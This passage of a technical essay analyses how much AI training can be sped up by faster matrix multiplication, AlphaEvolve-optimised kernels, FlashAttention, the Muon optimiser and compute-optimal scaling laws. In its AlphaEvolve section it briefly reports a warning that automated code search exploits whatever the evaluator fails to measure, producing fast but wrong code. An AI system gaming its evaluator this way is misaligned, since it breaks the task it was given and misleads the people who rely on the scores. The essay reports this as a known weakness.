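The original version was little use for training because language models work with ordinary numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed this obstacle a month later. The first program for that version also used 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by fixed constants. In October 2026 Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into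 practice*, brought these down to 204. Their cost formulas, and the equivalent ones for an improved form of Strassen's method with 15 additions per round, give these totals at size 4,096:

| Method | Multiplications of matrix entries | All operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68.7 billion | 137.4 billion |
| Strassen, improved form | 13.8 billion | 83.0 billion |
| 48 multiplications, 204 other operations | 12.2 billion | 90.1 billion |

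The newer method needs 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's but about 9 per cent more operations overall. It would overtake Strassen's only for matrices with more than about a million rows. Dumas and colleagues can reduce the number of operations further by first converting the matrices to a different form, but this also helps Strassen's method, and at size 4,096 the two are roughly equal.

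Theorists usually compare methods by their exponents, and by that standard both are long out of date. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. A little over half of the improvement came from treating the search for a better bound as a training problem with about 7 million adjustable parameters, and the rest came from having AlphaEvolve improve the training program. For *n* = 4,096, the change reduces *n* raised to the exponent by 0.13 per cent.

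By the end of November, OpenAI's exponent of 2.25 had overtaken this, and it looks like a much larger improvement. At size 4,096, the method's multiplication count is 4,096^2.25, or 134 million, times a constant factor that the exponent leaves out. The ordinary method uses 68.7 billion multiplications, 512 times as many as 134 million, so if the constant is above 512, the new method does more work at this size. The methods behind the earlier records have constants so large that nobody runs them. OpenAI's matching lower bound doesn't rule out an oracle finding a smaller constant. At size 4,096 the bound is only 67 million multiplications and divisions, which leaves plenty of room for a better practical method.

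### Why the saving can vanish on a chip

Counting operations leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that many AI developers have used for training, performs at its peak about 990 trillion arithmetic operations a second when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. Its main memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At the peak arithmetic rate, the ordinary method finishes the 4,096 × 4,096 product in 139 microseconds.

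One round of the improved Strassen method removes an eighth of this work and saves 17 microseconds, but it requires 15 additions of blocks with 2,048 rows. If each addition reads two blocks from main memory and writes a third, it moves 25 million bytes, and all 15 take about 113 microseconds. The whole product then takes about 70 per cent longer.

Strassen's method works better on larger matrices, because the arithmetic it saves grows with the cube of the matrix size while the memory traffic it adds grows only with the square. On these figures, the two balance at about 27,000 rows. Programmers can lower that threshold by doing the additions while the blocks are already in the chip's fast internal memory, so a round or two can save time on large matrices. But nobody would continue for 12 rounds, and the 12 per cent advantage of the 48-multiplication method depends on continuing down to single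 numbers. A program that applies the 4 × 4 method once and then switches to the ordinary one does 48 multiplications of blocks instead of the 49 in two rounds of Strassen, a saving of about 2 per cent.

The chips are better suited to the ordinary method than to Strassen's. Their matrix units multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single operation, so the ordinary method's additions take no extra time. Strassen's extra additions have to run on the chip's general-purpose units, which are several times slower.

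Rounding is another problem. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *f* = 0.001 and *h* = 1,000. The top-right entry, *af* + *bh*, should be 0.001. In Strassen's method, P₃ is 0.001 − 1,000, which rounds to −1,000. P₅ is 1,000, so the sum is 0. The method loses the 0.001 because it creates two large numbers that are supposed to cancel. This example is realistic, since bfloat16, one of the most common formats in training, keeps only two to three digits. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduces the error of the 48-multiplication method, but greater accuracy requires more operations. According to Dumas and colleagues, the best accurate version needs about 25 per cent more arithmetic for large matrices than their 204-operation version.

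"Exact" therefore describes the mathematics, not necessarily every digit that a chip returns. A careful engineer would still test Strassen's method in a low-precision format with a training run. Reordering a program's additions also changes the last digits, but usually by amounts that training easily tolerates.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each candidate. Novikov and colleagues describe the cycle that follows:

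1. AlphaEvolve draws an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. Candidates usually face quick, easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to harder tests.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, where they can inspire later changes.

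The 2025 version used a small, fast Gemini model to produce many suggestions and a larger one to produce occasional better ones. It needed thousands of suggestions, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so it was practical to spend around 100 hours of computing on scoring a single candidate.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by rewriting a program that searches for multiplication methods. It scored each version by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The successful version came from 15 changes. The evaluator also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, which made the final method exact.

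*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that in the version Google sells, customers run the evaluator on their own computers. AlphaEvolve sends out candidate programs, and the customer sends back scores. This is already close to an oracle. A company could use a restricted oracle the same way, by asking for faster code, timing the code it receives, and including the time in the next question.

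The evaluator is the weak point of this kind of search. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code with errors that the tests don't catch. For exact speed-ups, an oracle that proves theorems could rule out such errors by proving that the new code gives the same output as the old on every input.

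### A 23 per cent gain that became 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to a training run was an improved kernel rather than a new way to multiply. A kernel is a small program that carries out one computationally heavy operation on an AI chip. This one multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, on the company's own chips, called TPUs.

A chip's fast internal memory holds only a small part of a large matrix, so the kernel cuts the work into tiles. With larger tiles, the chip uses each number more times per fetch, and doubling a square tile's side roughly halves the amount of data it has to fetch. But a tile that is too large doesn't fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, and whatever else the program is doing, and engineers had spent months writing rules to choose it.

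Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule for choosing tile sizes. They collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work on and kept the other half for testing. They scored each candidate rule by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. Tile sizes don't affect the mathematics, so no candidate could make the kernel's answers wrong. After days of automated work, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

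The gap between 23 and 1 follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If one part of a job takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here the new training time is 0.99 of the old, and *s* is 1.23. So (1 − *p*) + *p*/1.23 = 0.99, which gives *p* ≈ 0.053, meaning the kernel took about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time. Even if the kernel had become infinitely fast, training would have sped up by less than 6 per cent. The actual compute-equivalent gain was 1.01. To double its training speed, Google would need 69 improvements that each removed 1 per cent of the remaining time.

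Later systems have produced larger gains on individual kernels. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MaxKernel*, present agents that write TPU kernels. On eight kernels that Google uses in production, their code was on average 2.32 times as fast as versions that people had written, according to Voss (2026), in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x*. On a set of 50 test tasks the figure was 1.58. What such gains do for a whole run depends again on how much of its time the kernels take:

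| Share of training time | Kernels 1.23 times as fast | Kernels 2.32 times as fast | Kernels infinitely fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 50 per cent | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 90 per cent | 1.20 | 2.05 | 10.00 |

A short answer can be enough for a useful gain. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

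−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* equals *m*, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly. This leaves fewer machines with idle processors but no free memory. The formula recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity on average. Users could extract a formula this short from a yes-or-no oracle with a few thousand questions.

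AlphaEvolve doesn't always beat what people have already tuned. Google applied it to rules inside compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and described the results in slides published by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project. On one task, AlphaEvolve started 33 per cent behind the existing rules and finished 0.2 per cent behind. On another, it finished 0.15 per cent behind, but its rule was much simpler. It did beat the manual rules by 7 per cent in an early test on a compiler for machine learning.

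### FlashAttention, an exact reordering

The best-known exact speed-up in language models is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. It concerns attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a score *s*ⱼ for every token *j* that it may look at. It then takes a weighted average of the lists of numbers *v*ⱼ that belong to those tokens:

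output = Σ e^(*s*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)

The straightforward program computes all the scores first. For a text of 8,192 tokens, they form a table of 67 million numbers, which takes up 134 million bytes at 16 bits per number, and a model has many such tables. The chip writes each table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads them back to compute the averages. These transfers take far longer than the arithmetic.

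FlashAttention computes the exact result without storing the whole table, even though no weight is final until the sum over all tokens is known. It keeps two running totals, one for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom. Suppose three tokens have e^(*s*) equal to 1, 3 and 4, and values 10, 20 and 40. After the first two tokens, the totals are 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70 and 1 + 3 = 4. The third token adds 4 × 40 = 160 to the first total and 4 to the second. The result is 230/8 = 28.75, the same as the full table would give. To stop e^(*s*) from growing too large for the number format, the program subtracts the largest score seen so far from every score. When it finds a larger score, it multiplies both totals by the same correction, which cancels in the division.

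During training, FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the straightforward program because it recomputes scores that the other program stores, but it is still faster. Dao and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, an early language model, about three times as fast as a popular implementation did. They also trained another model, BERT, 15 per cent faster than a record-setting run whose code was already highly tuned.

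This looks like a good example of what a restricted oracle could supply. The formula is a few symbols long, the sizes of a chip's memories are public, and "compute this with as little memory traffic as possible" is an easy question to write down. Proving the answer right takes a few lines of algebra. Somebody has to realise that memory traffic is the problem, but engineers can find that out by measuring.

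AlphaEvolve later improved FlashAttention. It edited code that a compiler had already optimised for GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes, and sped up the kernel by 32 per cent ("up to" 32.5 per cent in Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*). It also sped up the steps just before and after the kernel by 15 per cent. The code was used to run a model that answers users' requests, so none of this shortened a training run. Novikov and colleagues tested each edit on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input, which an oracle could have proved instead.

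### A chip circuit and a payments company

In 2025 AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of a TPU's matrix unit. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit without changing the circuit's results, and designers confirmed the change was correct. Google's other design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve's main contribution was finding it earlier.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Dean gave no figure for the saving. Chip designers routinely prove that two circuits always give the same output, so circuits are a natural subject for a restricted oracle. However, a better circuit has no benefit until the chips are made.

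The same announcement reported that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Unlike Gemini's 1 per cent gain, which came from doing the same arithmetic faster, this one came from changing the model itself. Klarna's model learns from billions of payment events, according to Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a profile of the data scientist who led the project. Over three weeks AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs and found what Klarna's engineers, in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's article, call "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". The new model's predictions were also better than the old one's.

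If the predictions changed, the new program doesn't compute the same thing as the old one, so at least part of the doubling isn't an exact speed-up, and no proof of equality could have replaced the training tests. InfoQ notes that Klarna kept its training reproducible to the last bit, but that only means running the new program twice gives the same model. Klarna's code had probably also been tuned less than Gemini's, which left more waste to remove.

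### How much waste is left

The gain from better kernels is limited because a chip can't run faster than its peak speed. Engineers measure how close a training run comes to that speed by dividing the operations it needs by the number its chips could have performed in the same time. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest version of its Llama 3 model in 2024. The chips spend the rest of the time waiting for memory or for other chips, or repeating work.

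If a run uses 40 per cent of peak, perfect code would make it at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. Real runs fall short of that limit because some of the waiting comes from the network between chips, which a better kernel can't fix, and because nobody runs thousands of chips without interruptions. A company can also make this gain only once, since code that runs at peak speed has no waste left to remove. If experts have already tuned a developer's code, the likely benefit is between Gemini's 1 per cent and that limit, and each further improvement should be harder to find.

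Doing fewer operations raises the limit. If the additions in Strassen's method took no time, one round of it would raise the limit by a factor of 8/7 and two rounds by 64/49, from 2.5 to about 3.3. Apart from the rounding problem, the method gives the same result as ordinary multiplication. Programmers can save much more by leaving work out, for instance by ignoring pairs of tokens that probably have little to do with each other. But then the model computes something different, and they have to train it to find out how the loss changes.

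Lower precision also speeds up the arithmetic. The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers need half as much memory traffic. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 0.4 per cent, while a common 8-bit format can change it by about 6 per cent. An oracle could prove a limit on the error in one multiplication. It would be much harder to prove that billions of such errors, fed back into the parameters at every step, do not change the final loss, so developers test this by training models.

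New chips raise the peak speed without changing the result, as long as they do the same arithmetic at the same precision. But no chip or kernel reduces the number of training steps. An optimiser that reaches the same loss in half the steps would double the speed of a run even if its chips were already working at their peak. It would also end with different parameters from the original optimiser, so a proof that the two give equal results could not be used to show that it works.

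## Better optimisers

Optimisation is an old branch of mathematics with theorems about how fast any method can converge, so people could ask a restricted oracle many questions about how to train a model in fewer steps.

### Steep and shallow directions

The simplest optimiser is gradient descent, which goes back to the 19th-century mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. At each step the computer works out the gradient, a list that gives, for every parameter, how quickly the loss rises as that parameter increases. It then moves all the parameters the other way:

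new parameters = old parameters − *η* × gradient

The number *η*, called the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, *x* and *y*, and its loss is (100*x*² + *y*²)/2, which is lowest when both are zero. The gradient is (100*x*, *y*), so each step multiplies *x* by 1 − 100*η* and *y* by 1 − *η*, where *η* is the learning rate. With *η* = 0.01, *x* reaches zero in one step, but *y* shrinks by only 1 per cent a step and takes 688 steps to fall to a thousandth of its starting value. A larger learning rate would speed up *y*, but if it exceeds 0.02, *x* overshoots zero by more each time. At 0.03, each step multiplies *x* by −2. The best learning rate, about 0.0198, takes 346 steps to shrink both parameters to a thousandth of their starting values. If the loss were equally steep in both directions, one step with the right learning rate would bring both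 to zero.

A common remedy is momentum, which means moving along a running average of recent gradients. When the steps overshoot in the steep direction, successive gradients there have opposite signs and largely cancel, while those in the shallow direction add up.

### What theory has settled

Suppose the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, and smooth, which means that its slope changes at a limited rate. Let *L* be the greatest curvature (100 in the example) and *R* the distance from the starting point to the minimum. After *k* steps, gradient descent is certain to bring the loss within *LR*²/(2*k*) of the lowest possible value. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a form of momentum with a better guarantee:

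2*LR*²/(*k* + 1)²

With *LR*² = 1 and 1,000 steps, the first bound is 0.0005 and the second is 0.000002, which is 250 times smaller.

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin had already proved that no method that learns about the loss only through gradients can guarantee better than a constant multiple of *LR*²/*k*² when there are many more parameters than steps. Language models easily meet that condition. Donghwan Kim and Jeffrey Fessler halved Nesterov's bound in 2016, and Yoel Drori proved a year later that no method of this kind can do better, so even an oracle could not supply one with a better worst-case guarantee.

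Some of the remaining open questions were not about speed. *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025) answered one of them with a proof that ChatGPT helped to find. Nesterov's bound shows that the loss approaches its minimum, but not that the parameters settle at one point instead of drifting among equally good ones. The new proof shows that they do settle. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recounts how the mathematicians gave ChatGPT a known proof for an idealised continuous version of the method and filtered out the invalid arguments it produced. The proof is the kind of answer a restricted oracle would give, but it does not make the method faster.

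### Why neural networks leave room

The lower bound concerns the worst smooth convex function. The function used to prove it links its parameters in a chain, so a method starting from zero can change only one more parameter at each step. A language model's gradient, by contrast, carries information about nearly all its parameters from early in training. The model's loss also isn't convex, so neither the guarantee nor the lower bound applies directly. An optimiser can do much better than the worst case if it exploits something that real networks have in common.

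Adam, the most popular optimiser of the past decade, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. In the example, at *x* = *y* = 1, it turns the gradient (100, 1) into roughly (1, 1), so both parameters move towards zero at the same speed. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay.

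This correction works because the steep direction lies along a single parameter. Turning the same bowl by 45 degrees makes the loss steep when *x* and *y* rise together and shallow when one rises as the other falls. At *x* = 2 and *y* = 0, the gradient is (101, 99). Adam turns it into about (1, 1), which points entirely along the steep direction and makes no progress in the shallow one.

### Muon's step

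Muon, an optimiser that Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, presented, gets round this by treating each matrix of parameters as a whole. The gradient for a matrix *W* is a matrix *G* of the same shape. At each step, Muon does the following:

1. It updates a running average of the gradients, the momentum matrix: *M* ← 0.9*M* + 0.1*G*.
2. It orthogonalises *M*, at least approximately.
3. It subtracts *η* times the result from *W*.

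A matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, and the stretch factors are its singular values. Orthogonalising a matrix keeps the directions and sets every factor to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5) has singular values 100 and 1, and orthogonalising it gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Scaling each entry separately, as Adam does, would turn all four entries into 1. The resulting matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so the weaker direction is lost.

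A theorem supports this choice by showing that, among all changes to *W* whose largest singular value stays within a set limit, Muon's exact step lowers the loss the most, to a first approximation. The theorem does not show whether limiting the largest singular value is a good way to train a language model.

### A question about polynomials

Standard methods for finding singular values are poorly suited to AI chips. *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) reports that using one to orthogonalise exactly in a small GPT-2 model doubled the time per training step.

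Muon therefore uses a method that needs only matrix multiplication and addition. Multiplying *M* by its transpose (*M* with rows and columns swapped) and then by *M* again cubes each singular value and leaves the directions unchanged. Combining such products can apply any polynomial with only odd powers to the singular values. Muon first divides *M* by its overall size so that all singular values lie between 0 and 1. The polynomial must then bring them all close to 1. Such a polynomial approximates the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

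The classical choice, Newton–Schulz, applies 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*³ again and again. Large values soon reach 1, but small ones grow by at most half in each round. Amsel and colleagues asked which sequence of polynomials gives the smallest worst-case error over a whole interval of starting values. They proved that choosing the best polynomial for each round in turn, given the range left by the round before, also gives the best sequence overall. This isn't obvious, since a worse first round might have prepared the ground for a better second one. For cubic polynomials and starting values between 0.01 and 1, a singular value of 0.01 grows like this:

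| Round | Newton–Schulz | Best cubic for each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.844 |
| 6 | 0.114 | 0.982 |

Newton–Schulz takes 13 rounds to reach the accuracy that the best cubics reach in six, with the same amount of computation per round. Programmers can calculate the polynomials once and store them.

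Muon's developers had already found a shortcut by numerical search, the polynomial 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. After five rounds, it turns both 1 and 0.01 into about 0.70. Its output never settles at 1, but the learning rate can compensate for an error that all the singular values share. Amsel and colleagues replaced it with their own fifth-degree polynomials, which need the same amount of computation per round. On a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of text, this lowered the final loss from 3.398 to 3.340. With ten billion tokens and weight decay, the improvement was much smaller, from 2.921 to 2.913.

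In tests on a smaller model, two or three rounds gave a worse loss than five or six, but neither further rounds nor exact orthogonalisation brought any improvement. On this evidence, a better answer to the polynomial question would not have helped the training run.

Nevertheless, developers of larger models use more rounds. The Chinese company DeepSeek used ten for its 1.6-trillion-parameter model (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia used 16, and found that exact orthogonalisation gave a slightly lower loss than their approximation on a 30-billion-parameter model. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) may explain why more rounds help. In models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the singular values of the scaled momentum matrix shrink as models grow, and smaller values need more rounds. The decline is mild in most layers,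 so the usual settings should remain accurate enough there.

### What orthogonalising costs

One round with a fifth-degree polynomial takes three matrix products, or about 6 × 4,096³ FLOP for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Training the same matrix takes 6 × 4,096² FLOP per token. The extra work, as a share of the training work, is therefore

(number of rounds) × 4,096 / (number of tokens per step).

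Khona and colleagues used 25 million tokens per step. At that size, five rounds add 0.08 per cent to the arithmetic and 16 rounds add 0.26 per cent. With 131,000 tokens per step, five rounds add 16 per cent.

The time lost can be far greater than this suggests. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models, using one chip. Muon won all 20 pairs of runs when both optimisers had equal data. But the standard Muon code took up over half of the training time, and AdamW did better on language when both had equal time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in image and video generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon learned more per step at every size, but its overhead cancelled some or all of the benefit.

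Large runs also split each matrix over many chips. With AdamW, every chip can update its own piece, but Muon needs either the whole matrix in one place or a lot of communication between chips. *Dion3* (2026) partly credits luck for the success of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that first used Muon on a very large model. The software of the time happened to split matrices conveniently, and most of the model's matrices were small. Making Muon efficient on other models largely means rearranging exact computations, which an oracle could help with.

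### How much faster is it?

Jordan and colleagues claimed that models trained with Muon learn over 30 per cent more from the same data. They also reported that Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35 in a contest to train a small GPT-2 model quickly. Moonshot then reported a gain of 2 for models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reported a smaller gain of 1.11 to 1.18, because Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens.

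These figures depend on how thoroughly each team had searched for AdamW's best learning rate and other settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only AdamW's learning rate doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter recipe that many papers had used as their baseline. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

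Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each optimiser one setting at a time until no change helped. They measured each alternative's gain as the ratio of the data AdamW needed to the data the alternative needed to reach the same loss. No ratio exceeded 1.4. The best alternatives, including Muon, all treated each matrix as a whole, but their advantage shrank from 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW but no longer scored better on tests, averaging 66.98 against AdamW's 67.15. They predicted from fitted curves that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

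Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed the decline in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They found that Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when settings were adjusted properly for each model size, but vanished quickly when they were not. Wen and colleagues had adjusted only Muon's learning rate as models grew, while Qiu and colleagues found that its weight decay should shrink too. This difference in tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in compute, so even a small tuning error could noticeably change the measured gain.

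Results from 2026 mostly support a lasting advantage for Muon. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) put Muon's gain at 1.55 and a new variant's at 2.01. The curves for all three optimisers fell at nearly the same rate, so the gains should hold as compute grows. Khona and colleagues trained two models well beyond the size at which Wen and colleagues had predicted a reversal. One had 30 billion parameters, of which each token used only 3 billion, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion, of which each token used only 8 billion, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both. On the larger model, Muon's average score was higher than AdamW's in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

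Muon was also better at handling more tokens per step. This lets a developer spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, though it doesn't save any FLOP.

Several AI companies now train models with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* cites faster convergence and greater stability as the reasons for choosing it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-5 as models trained with it. Large companies probably wouldn't take on the extra engineering without some gain, but their choice doesn't show how large the gain is. Most of the careful comparisons fit a gain of between 1.1 and 1.6 times. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, likewise measured less than a twofold gain from the choice of optimiser.

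Even a real gain in the main run may not last through fine-tuning, the further training on a narrower set of examples that developers usually do before releasing a model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once the main run had used enough data, models trained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter. If this holds at the largest scales, comparisons that stop at the end of the main run overstate Muon's value.

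### Optimisers that machines found

Before people designed Muon, an automated search had already found a competitive optimiser, Lion. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a computer search through small programs for update rules, test them on training tasks that needed little compute, and keep the best. Lion keeps a running average of gradients and moves every parameter by the same distance, up or down according to the average's sign. In effect, it applies the sign function to each entry of a matrix, while Muon applies it to the singular values.

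Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running number per parameter instead of two. Its speed has held up less well in tests by Wen and colleagues, where it roughly matched AdamW, at worst 5 per cent slower, and fell further behind as models grew. Searches like the one that found Lion test so many candidates that they have to use small tasks, and a rule that wins on those may not win on large ones.

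Later searches have not produced a successor to Muon. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolutionary search whose best rule beat Adam on image tasks and, like Lion, used signs. In *CliffSearch* (2026), language-model agents started from Muon, Adam and AdamW and wrote new optimisers over three generations of only eight candidates each. In one setting, none of the new optimisers beat the original Adam. An agent in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) improved a live recommendation service, but only by swapping one well-known optimiser for another.

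These were small searches, and systems that solve famous open problems might do much better. But they would still need scores from training runs, which are less reliable than a proof checker's result. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a reported improvement to Muon's weight decay. Carefully tuning the original version removed about 90 per cent of the gain at small scale. The rest was real and grew with model size.

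### What only training could show

A restricted oracle could have supplied most of Muon's mathematics. The theorem about the fastest step and the result about polynomials both have exact statements and proofs. The answers are also short. For example, five rounds of a fifth-degree polynomial need only 15 stored numbers. An oracle might also have proposed the whole update rule, which takes a few lines of code.

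But the claim that equalising singular values helps a language model learn is about networks and human writing, and researchers established it by training models. Theory did not reliably predict the details either. Nesterov momentum, which is hard to improve on for convex problems, brought no benefit when Khona and colleagues added it to Muon, though DeepSeek included it. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to explain why Muon is fast early in training and tends to overshoot near the end. The analysis suggests switching to AdamW partway through, and tests on language models supported this, but researchers still have to find the best moment to switch by experiment.

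Small improvements are particularly hard to confirm. Wen and colleagues treated settings as near-optimal if their loss was within 0.0064 of the best. For a loss of about 3, that is 0.2 per cent, or roughly 4 per cent of compute by Qiu and colleagues' rule. If an oracle suggested an optimiser that saved 3 per cent of compute, even a careful comparison might miss the improvement.

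## Learning theory and scaling laws

Besides choosing an optimiser, developers must decide how large to make the model, how much text to train it on, and how to set numbers such as the learning rate. Learning theory studies these choices mathematically, including how much data a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they have to make these choices in advance. A bad choice can waste half the budget, and a short formula may be enough to correct it.

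### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

Training costs about 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A fixed amount of compute *C* can therefore pay for a large model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with the formula

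*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws.

The best division of the budget follows from school calculus:

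1. Since *C* = 6*ND*, write *K* for *C*/6 and replace *D* with *K*/*N*. The loss becomes *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*(*N*/*K*)^β, which depends only on *N*.
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *N* is zero. Multiplying it by *N* gives α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. At this point, a model with 1 per cent more parameters and 1 per cent less text gains as much from the first change as it loses from the second.
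3. Solving for *N* and *D* gives *N* = *G* · *K*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* = *K*^(α/(α+β)) / *G*, where *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so with a hundred times the compute, the parameters and the text should each grow tenfold. If α is larger than β, more of any extra compute should go to text.

The algebra gives no actual sizes until someone measures the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues printed *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies each set of constants to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model:

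| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| 2022, before rounding (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| 2024 correction | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 shrinks the recommended model by a fifth. The rest of the difference arose because Hoffmann and colleagues mistakenly averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that their curve-fitting program stopped too early.

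The mistake did little harm because the researchers had also estimated the balance in two other ways, and both suggested that parameters and training text should grow at roughly the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. This took about as much compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

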